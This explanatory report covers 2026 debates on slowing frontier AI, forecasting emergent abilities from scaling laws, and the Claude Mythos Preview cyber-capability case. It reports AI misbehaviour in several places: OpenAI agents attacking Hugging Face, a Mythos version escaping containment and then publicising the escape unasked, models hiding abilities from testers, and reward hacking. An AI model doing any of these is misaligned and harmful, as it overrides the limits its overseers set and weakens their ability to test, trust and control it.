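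In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could do it safely and controllably. Under such a rule, developers would have to convince scientists and the public that a system was safe, even if opponents had not shown that it was dangerous.

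Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar included a similar idea in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in the United States Congress in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists.

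Banning precursor traits would let officials act before a system became superintelligent, but somebody would have to test for those traits. Legislators therefore face the same difficulty as companies that set capability thresholds. A low limit bans useful systems, and a high one leaves little margin for unexpected abilities.

### Slowing down so that testing can keep up

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies that build the most advanced models published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta among their employers and Amodei among the signatories. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the signatories soon numbered 1,324 and included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

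Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories of an open letter asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not say that it was necessary yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies and governments that had not prepared early would be unable to coordinate later, or would have to do so by much worse means.

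Companies have trouble slowing down on their own because they lose ground to the others if they do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by refusing to cooperate, although all would be better off if they cooperated.

On 12 September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the time to slow down had arrived, and he gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second was his alarm at the attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out on Hugging Face. He worried that in 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked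 computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

When an earlier open letter called for a pause in 2023, Amodei saw little sense in one. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so he thought researchers could not have used the extra time well. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. MIRI wants to stop well short of the danger, but in Amodei's view extra time becomes valuable only when models are capable enough to be worth studying, so developers must first get fairly close to the danger.

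His plan has three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with much the same access as employees. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí* adds that evaluators at Anthropic would have desks, access badges and company laptops, and could publish their findings without interference. Anthropic immediately committed to this step.

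Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI could advance unchecked. They would set checkpoints tied to particular abilities. For example, a developer whose model could escape ordinary containment would need certification before going further. Amodei wanted the government to support this coordination and exempt it from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The third and hardest step is coordinating with authoritarian governments, including China's.

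The second step resembles an older proposal by Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*. Under their scheme, a developer whose model failed tests for dangerous capabilities would pause some of its work and notify the other developers, who would also pause related work until there were adequate safeguards.

In November, Amodei proposed laws that would go further than his first step. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the laws would let authorities block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed unacceptable risks. A company that had trained a much more capable model would also have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, to give human researchers time to study it.

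Anthropic is trying a voluntary wait of 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei recommends. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the wait could get longer. The company also postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027, and will postpone it again if its security and safety work is not ready.

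Pacing AI development requires more monitoring than companies do now. A checkpoint works only if someone can measure the ability that triggers it, and a waiting period helps only if researchers learn something during it. Both could miss a dangerous ability that nobody thought to look for.

### How industry leaders and critics responded

Several of Amodei's competitors supported him. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who promised to admit independent evaluators too and saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. OpenAI had already paused training Astra for just over two weeks. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct and pointed to his own proposal for a standards body that would work with federal agencies and national laboratories on testing.

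Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds AI models, wrote that "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. This would reduce misuse by customers but would not stop a model from causing harm during the company's own tests, as happened with Hugging Face.

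Other people in the industry questioned the companies' motives. The technology investor David Sacks said that nothing was stopping them from slowing down on their own. Critics had made the same point about the July letter, and The AI Daily Brief found merit in it (*The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down*, 2026). Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, accused the largest companies of forming a cartel. The prisoner's dilemma explains why a sincere company might want a rule that also binds its competitors, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead could ask for the same rule.

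In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei was sincere but doubted that embedded evaluators would be independent. Amodei had compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines.

Karpf also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Evaluators who earn a fifth of what their colleagues do will eventually apply to join the company, and those who earn as much will depend on people with a stake in its success. Karpf compared this to the relationship between Enron, an energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Amodei's November proposals would supply some of the government authority that Karpf found missing, but they would not solve the problem of pay.

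Some critics want much more restraint. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Anthropic was still racing towards superintelligence. Amodei believes that a leading company can draw its competitors towards better safety practices, but concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks spreading them is not worth the acceleration.

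These responses only partly fit Yudkowsky's prediction. The heads of leading companies could say publicly that AI should slow down, and their main rivals agreed. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that others saw this as a marketing exercise, and that the American and Chinese governments both rejected the call to slow down.

### Objections to restraint

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that anyone could enforce a halt, and earlier in 2026 Amodei dismissed even a substantial slowdown as untenable. MIRI's answer is that companies train the largest models on huge numbers of specialised chips, which governments could track and confine to known sites. These controls would be more effective against new pretraining runs than against people improving existing models with better scaffolds, which takes far less equipment.

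Rivalry with China is a bigger problem for Amodei than for MIRI. The Indian Express reports that he wants to preserve the American lead by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, protecting models from theft and preventing unauthorised distillation (training one model on another's answers). Companies could then use part of that lead to make their models safer.

MIRI thinks nobody can win the race, because ASI would destroy the country that built it along with everyone else. A government convinced of this would have a selfish reason to stop, whatever its rivals did. One that thought disaster merely possible might still accept the risk rather than let a rival build ASI first. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, which criticises an earlier version of Amodei's plans, doubts that other countries will cooperate with rules they had no part in writing.

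Restraint could also delay cures and other benefits. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence reply that it would not affect most useful AI, although the pause in the Sanders bill would cover more. Whether a delay is justified depends on how long it lasts and how likely disaster is. MIRI quotes Hinton's suggestion that governments should assume a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years, which amounts to an average of 800 million deaths in a population of eight billion.

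About 60 million people die each year. Even if AI could prevent all of those deaths, the 10% estimate would justify a delay of about 13 years, if the delay removed the whole risk. A 1% chance of disaster would justify little more than one year. This calculation leaves out future generations, and including them would strengthen the case for caution. It suggests that a short slowdown is worthwhile even for people who think disaster is unlikely, but that a halt lasting generations is justified only if the danger is thought to be much higher or people not yet born are also considered.

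A pause might also lead to a larger jump later. Suppose a government freezes the size of training runs for three years while the supply of computing power doubles every year. When the freeze ends, a developer could use eight times as much computing power as before in a single step, along with three years of improved methods. That would violate the assumption in DeepMind's safety strategy that such inputs increase gradually.

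Governments could reduce the jump in capabilities after a freeze by limiting chip production and lifting the freeze in stages. A steady slowdown should produce a smaller jump than a stop followed by a restart, but it may still produce one. Anthropic, for instance, has continued small-scale research while postponing its next pretraining run. If companies followed Musk's suggestion and withheld new abilities while research continued, outsiders might see no progress for some time and then a lot at once.

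### Where the two camps part

Defenders of monitoring expect AI progress to be regular enough for tests and safety margins to catch most dangerous abilities in time. Supporters of restraint reply that missing even one could be catastrophic.

They also disagree about what it means when a model passes a test. If testers miss abilities mainly because their prompts and tools are poor, they can improve them. But if capable models can hide their abilities, as MIRI fears, a good result may offer little reassurance however hard the testers work.

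AI models can become more capable after release, and retesting them may reveal these gains too late. A halt to training would not prevent the gains, because people could keep improving the models they already had. Supporters of a halt therefore have a reason to want it early, while existing models are weaker.

Amodei and MIRI still disagree about timing. Amodei moved towards restraint when he concluded that AI was speeding up its own development. He still expects researchers to learn from each new model, and wants to give them more time to do so. MIRI expects the decisive warning to be disputed or never to come, and wants governments to halt AI development without waiting for it.

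## Can new abilities be foreseen from smaller models?

Developers usually train small models before they commit to a large one. If small models gave reliable signs of what the large one could do, a company could have safeguards ready before a dangerous model existed. Whether such signs exist has been debated since 2022. Researchers can now forecast some test scores well, but the pace of progress in 2026 still surprised many forecasters.

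### Why loss is easier to predict than abilities

Researchers call the power law that links a model's loss to its training resources a scaling law. In one simple version, the loss of a model with N parameters is

L(N) = (N/c)^α

where c and α are constants that researchers estimate from past models. The exponent α is negative, so larger models have a lower loss. If α were −0.1, every tenfold increase in size would cut the loss by about 21%. Developers can therefore fit the curve to cheap training runs and read off the loss of an expensive one.

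Language models predict text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The loss on one token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that raises this probability from 1% to 2% lowers its loss, even though its best guess is probably still wrong. Researchers can therefore see small models improving long before those models get anything right. They average the loss over so many tokens that luck hardly affects the result.

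A hard test may contain only a few hundred questions, and small models may get none of them right. If they all score zero, forecasters have no trend to extend.

### The dispute over sudden jumps

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and this became the standard definition in the debate. Performance stays close to random guessing up to a certain scale and then rises well above chance. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) counts 137 abilities on Wei, Tay and colleagues' list.

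GPT-3 learned arithmetic somewhere between 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. LaMDA, a family of Google models, made the same jump, but only with about five times as much computing power as GPT-3 had needed to start improving. The scale at which an ability appears therefore depends on more than the ability itself, and Wei and colleagues noted that better training data could make an ability appear at a smaller scale.

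Another example is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word means the same thing in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Its developers suspected the cause was its design, which reads text in one direction only, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same one-directional design, once it had 540 billion parameters and several times GPT-3's computing power. GPT-3 had therefore failed because of its scale, not because of the design its developers suspected.

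Techniques can also become useful only in larger models. Asking a model to write out its reasoning improved its answers only in models with more than about 100 billion parameters, so anyone who tried this on small models would have concluded it was useless.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Two scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. One rule gives credit only if the output matches the right answer exactly, and the other only if the model's top choice in a multiple-choice question is correct, so neither gives credit for an answer that is nearly right.

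If a task needs ten correct steps, and a model gets each step right with probability p regardless of how it does on the others, its chance of completing the task is p¹⁰. For a task with n steps, the chance is pⁿ.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of completing 10 steps | Chance of completing 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| 70% | 3% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 3% |
| 95% | 60% | 19% |
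| 99% | 90% | 72% |

When p rises from 50% to 70%, the chance of completing the ten-step task rises by less than 3 percentage points. When p rises from 70% to 90%, it rises by 32 points. Someone who looked only at completed tasks would see almost no progress for a long time and then a sudden leap.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by asking GPT-3 models of several sizes to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. The share of exactly correct answers jumped with scale. When the researchers instead counted the wrong digits in the same answers, they found steady improvement. They also gave the models many more problems, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will probably score zero on a test with a hundred questions. With enough questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

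As a further check, the researchers used harsher scoring to create sudden jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported the work under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable".

### What smooth progress means for warning

The mirage argument supports monitoring in one respect. Testers who measure the individual steps of a task can foresee an ability while the score for completed tasks is still near zero. A company whose models got 70% of the steps right, and were improving, would have reason to prepare.

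However, harm often depends on completing the whole task. An attack that fails at the ninth of ten steps does not take over the network. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, point out that the outcome of interest may itself be all or nothing in many settings that matter for policy. Scoring only exact answers gives no credit for partial progress, but it is a fair way to judge whether an attack works. The arithmetic therefore supports both camps, because the underlying skill grew smoothly but the ability that matters still arrived abruptly.

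Longer tasks make the change sharper. The simulated corporate attack that GPT-5.5 completed for the UK's AI Security Institute had 32 steps. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model that got each one right 90% of the time would complete all 32 in about 3% of attempts. At 99% per step, it would succeed in 72% of attempts. A tester who saw 90% accuracy on single steps might think the model was already good at the work and not expect further improvement to matter so much.

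A 3% success rate can also be unsafe. An attacker who can make a hundred independent attempts, and can tell when one has worked, has a more than 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real steps are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. One mistake may lead a model into others, but a model that notices its mistakes can fix them, which could raise its completion rate far above the figures in the table. To forecast success on a long task, testers need to know what the steps are, how hard each one is and how errors combine.

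Some jumps also remain when researchers change the metric. Wei and colleagues had already looked at six BIG-Bench tasks and found that models were assigning more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. They agreed that harsh scoring could hide progress, but they could not use the hidden progress to predict when scores would rise. They also found jumps on classification tasks, so the lack of credit for intermediate steps could not fully explain the jumps.

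### Forecasting a score before it leaves zero

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tried predicting abilities from loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, then gave each model 12 tests. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

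On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily as loss fell. The other four were a set of exam questions and a set of mathematical word problems in each language. The models did no better than guessing on these four until their loss fell to about 2.2. The researchers also scored the two sets of exam questions by the probability each model gave to the correct choice, a measure that can rise gradually, and found the same threshold.

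*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that this dispute is about both a metric's mathematical form and what the metric shows about mastery of a task.

Du and colleagues found the threshold only because some of their models had crossed it. They also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens, and these scored close to chance on all four tests. A researcher with only those 28 models could not have known that scores would start to rise at 2.2. The threshold also depends on the training text and on how the developer divides text into tokens, so it does not carry over to other companies' models.

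Snell and colleagues looked for an earlier sign. They took models that were too weak to do a task and fine-tuned them, meaning that they trained them further on examples of it. The fine-tuned models began to succeed at a higher loss than ordinary models needed, and more examples moved the starting point further. The researchers described this with the formula

E(D) = k · log(D)^α + C

where D is the number of training examples, E is the loss at which performance rises above chance, and k, α and C are constants fitted to the results. By extending the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, they could estimate when a model would succeed without fine-tuning.

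They tested the method on exam questions, mathematical word problems, common-sense questions and judgements about grammar, using partly trained versions of an open model. In every case, the method predicted the loss at which the ability would appear to within 0.1 of the true value. Some predictions needed only models trained with a quarter of the computing power that the ability required. That would give two years' notice if developers doubled their computing power every year, but only six months if they doubled it every three months.

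Larger open models could already do all four tasks, so the researchers knew there was a point at which each ability appeared. To apply the method to a dangerous ability, testers would need worked examples of the task and would have to train a model on them.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, looked much further ahead by making the test easier instead of changing the model. They showed models part of a worked solution, hid some of its words, or let a stronger model influence the choice of each token. Scores rose smoothly as the help increased. Without help, models in one family scored near zero on mathematical word problems until their training used about 10²² arithmetic operations. With half the words of the solution visible, models trained with a thousandth of that computing power scored above 7%.

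More help affected scores in much the same way as a larger model did, so the researchers could fit a single formula to both:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

C is the logarithm of the model's computing power or size, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. F is the floor at which scores stay until the ability appears, L and A are the lower and upper ends of the curve, and the β terms set its position and steepness. Setting H to zero gives a forecast for the original test.

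Van Adrichem and colleagues used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to forecast how well a model trained with 1,000 times as much computing power would do on word problems. The larger model got 25.9% of the problems right, and the forecast was within 3 percentage points. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. The new method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3 across several model families and three tests, including competition mathematics and very hard expert questions.

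This is strong evidence that a score of zero can hide a predictable trend. But the method needs either a correct solution to each problem or a stronger model to give hints. Testers can supply solutions for school mathematics, but not for an attack that exploits a flaw nobody has discovered. The main results also exclude cases where every model in a family scored zero, so they are little help in estimating how often the method would give a false alarm.

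Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied how capable post-training can make a model with a given amount of pretraining. They used about 5,000 existing and 2,000 new evaluations. For each of six tests, they drew a curve meant to lie above 98% of the models' scores at each level of computing power. They fitted each curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, usually about three months later.

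On four tests, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the target. But too many new models scored above the curve in advanced mathematics and, to a lesser extent, on a test of following instructions. Base models scored far below the curve on both of these tests but close to it on a test of knowledge, so the forecasts were least reliable where post-training can raise scores the most.

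The comparison covered only models within the same range of computing power, so it does not show that the curves can predict the abilities of larger ones. The curve was also only modestly more accurate than a flat line that ignored computing power, missing the target by 2.2 points on average, compared with 3.6 for the flat line. Zhang and colleagues note that a new training recipe could push scores above the curve, but a monitor would see this only once the models existed.

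### How forecasts fared in 2026

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki reported the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI evaluator METR, analysed these figures. Across 13 models, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

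A break like this can be consistent with a scaling law. The law predicts the loss that a given method will reach with given resources, but not when a company will obtain those resources or find a better method. If resources grew at a steady rate and methods stayed the same, a power law would make loss fall slightly more slowly each year. A forecaster who knew the law exactly could still be badly wrong about when a given loss would be reached.

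OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power and less to automation, although AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, offers the similar but more ordinary explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the acceleration would resemble the jump that might follow a pause in development, and the new pace might not last.

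The measurements could also be misleading. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, and that OpenAI admits it tested the models on a small amount of data. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break. A change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens could also distort the measurements, but OpenAI made that change with GPT-4o in 2024, well before the acceleration.

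Even an accurate loss trend would have been a poor guide to what OpenAI's models could do. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports figures that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published in December. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses of about 0.90, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index that combines many tests of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below both o1 and o3.

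Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good answers. Kaplan (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026) still considers loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But someone who tracked only OpenAI's pretraining loss would have missed most of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025.

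Two indices of ability showed no break matching the 2026 acceleration, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). To explain the mismatch, METR's researchers hypothesized that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

Forecasters also underestimated how fast Anthropic would progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the difference. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

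Outsiders lacked data on Anthropic's unreleased models. Apart from a jump at Claude Mythos Preview, the public models could be read as showing no change in the pace of progress. The acceleration became much clearer once METR included the unreleased models.

The cause of the acceleration is disputed. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and that neither company has shown a second doubling. Perhaps Anthropic benefited later than OpenAI from large-scale training in reasoning. Epoch AI also linked the earlier acceleration to reasoning models. If this explanation is right, the new pace is not good evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. Even so, forecasters failed to predict when the change would come.

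The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts in its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because it estimated that AI was already speeding up one company's research. All its forecasters now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development substantially. Previously, the forecaster with the earliest timeline had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. Forecasts that can move by more than a year in one revision are a weak basis for planning safeguards that take a year to build.

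Forecasts can also overestimate progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares predictions with data on how OpenAI uses AI internally. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than either the original AI 2027 scenario or an extension of METR's benchmark trend implied. Naam argues that this is because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can grade, while real work is messier. Benchmark progress may therefore be a poor guide to when an AI system could carry out a long real-world attack, which would also involve messy work.

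### Knowing which ability to ask about

Every method for forecasting a score starts with a test that someone has already written. Wei and colleagues observed that developers do not explicitly include most tasks in pretraining and probably do not know the full range of tasks their models can do. They suggested looking for future abilities among the tests that all models at the time failed, including dozens in BIG-Bench. This approach is sensible, but it covers only tasks that somebody has thought of.

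OpenAI's experience with mathematics shows that testing for the right ability may not be enough to predict when it will appear. The company had been evaluating its models partly on unsolved problems for more than a year when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76 and groundbreaking results began to arrive one after another. The timing surprised OpenAI. An almost correct proof doesn't count as a solution, so steady progress in the underlying skills could easily have gone unseen.

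Pachocki matches earlier losses with abilities in the same way. GPT-3.5 could converse fluently at a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 could use step-by-step reasoning well at about 0.91. Major abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8. He stresses that nobody could tell beforehand that these abilities would appear at those levels. Mowshowitz reports that Yudkowsky made the same point in response to the figures.

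The changes in loss look small. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37% at a loss of 0.99 and about 47% at a loss of 0.76. Nobody could have predicted from that difference that the model would start solving famous problems in mathematics.

Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at losses between about 0.68 and 0.70. He does not know what they will be, and he thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them. At the pace METR measured after February 2026, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with more than two and a half years at the earlier pace.

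He proposes that companies agree on a limit, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Reaching the limit would serve as the warning, so nobody would need to predict which ability will appear next. The limit would be hard to choose because some text is inherently unpredictable and nobody knows how low loss can go. OpenAI expects smaller falls in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach that minimum.

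Kaplan supports shared measures but objects to relying on a loss limit alone. IT之家 reports that he argues such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. It could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. He would combine several checks, including an index of abilities after post-training and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. An index can capture gains that pretraining loss misses, but it will detect an unanticipated capability only if one of its tests requires that capability.

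## Claude Mythos Preview: a sudden jump found before release

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was far better at attacking software than the company's earlier models. Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to do this. The company discovered the ability before release and gave access only to selected partners. The case is the best recent evidence that testing can catch an unanticipated capability.

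### From first use to announcement

Early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable in general. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company was worried enough that, for the first time, it reviewed a model's alignment for 24 hours before staff could use it widely. An early version went into internal use on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement.

During those weeks, a small team of researchers tried the model on real software. An attacker needs to find vulnerabilities, which are flaws that leave a program open to attack, and write exploits, which are code that takes advantage of those flaws. In March, when staff were already using Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. A month later, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*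 (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the new model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

The table compares the two models. The last two tests were not available when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Their results come from *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in May.

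| Test | Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce 1,507 known flaws from short descriptions | 67% | 83% |
| Firefox 147 | Write working exploits for known flaws in a browser | 2 successes in several hundred attempts | 181 successes in 250 attempts |
| OSS-Fuzz | Reach the highest of five levels of severity, from about 7,000 starting points | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitBench | Gain full control through 41 known flaws in a browser engine | 0 | 21 |
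| ExploitGym | Exploit 898 known flaws within two hours each | 15 | 157 |

The improvement on CyberGym, which mainly requires a model to reproduce a flaw, looks like ordinary progress. The jump appears in the tests that require a complete exploit. The Firefox figure needs care because Anthropic removed several of the browser's defences for the test, and almost every success relied on the same two flaws. When the researchers removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models.

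Carlini and colleagues think the ability came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently. That makes the ability hard to avoid, because the same improvements also make a model better at repairing software.

Writing an exploit is another many-step task in which steady gains in skill can look like a sudden jump. ExploitBench measures 16 separate achievements on the way to full control. Models older than Opus 4.6 could only trigger the flaws. Opus 4.6 got somewhat further, and Mythos Preview reached the upper levels in about half the cases. A tester using this scale in February might have noticed that Opus 4.6 was already partway to full control. But Cheng and colleagues write that when Anthropic released its results, no public test of exploit writing was hard enough to measure what Mythos Preview could do.

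### The decision to restrict access

Anthropic's Project Glasswing offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, on the condition that they used it only for cybersecurity. The Decoder reported that about 50 companies had access. Anthropic wanted defenders to be able to fix the most important systems before models with similar abilities became common, which it expected within 6 to 12 months.

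Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that its decision to restrict the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that safety policy, the company assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It restricted the model mainly because of its cyber abilities, which it assessed separately.

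Restricting release also did not address risks inside the company. In one test, researchers asked an early version to escape from a locked-down computer and send a message to the person running the test. It did both, then posted details of its escape on several public websites without being asked. Anthropic had already made this version available to its own staff.

### How large the jump was

Some people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public later in April, and its scores looked much the same as Mythos Preview's. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported that Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level hacking puzzles. Gentic.news describes a later comparison in which GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%. No wave of cyberattacks followed GPT-5.5's release.

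Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity tests into one index in June. Most of the tests measure how well a model can write exploits. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain, but both models were ahead of the trend even at the low end of their intervals.

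Epoch AI gives two reasons why many people had missed the gap. One is that several of the tests were saturated, meaning that the best models were already close to the highest possible score. An index like Epoch AI's places models and tests on the same scale. In its usual form, a model's expected score on a test is

score = σ(a(C − D))

where C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is again the S-shaped curve. Suppose that a is 1, and that one model is 4 points above the difficulty of a test while another is 6 points above it. Their expected scores are 98.2% and 99.8%. If the test has 40 tasks, the better model will solve less than one more task on average, which is easy to mistake for luck. On a test that is 5 points harder, the same models would score 27% and 73%.

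Faulty questions make the problem worse because they can make a perfect score impossible. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the tasks in CyberGym had descriptions too vague to identify the right flaw, so a model that scores 95% may have no room to improve. The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 became clear only after researchers published harder tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

Anthropic had the same difficulty with its own index, which covers abilities of all kinds. Most of the index's tests were too easy for Mythos Preview. The company could tell that its models had begun improving faster, but its estimates of the new pace ranged from 1.86 to 4.3 times the old one, depending on where it placed the start of the change.

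The other reason is that people had tested different versions of Mythos Preview. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Some testers had used an early checkpoint that was very close to GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. People who saw little difference between the companies' models may therefore have been right about the version they tested.

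### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The sceptics have a better case on finding vulnerabilities. Epoch AI knew of no test of this skill that was still hard enough to be useful, so it looked at public records from 21 organisations. They recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 average, and 262% more in May. The rise is consistent with a much better model, but Project Glasswing also provided up to $100 million in free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

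AISLE, a security start-up, claims that some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic presented as examples of Mythos Preview's skill. Recognising a flaw is easier if someone has already pointed the model to the right code, so this does not show that small models would have found the flaws unaided.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was more advanced at finding problems than earlier tools. However, curl is one of the most heavily inspected programs in the world. If earlier tools had left few flaws to find, even a far better model would have found little, so checking curl, like a saturated test, might not reveal an improvement.

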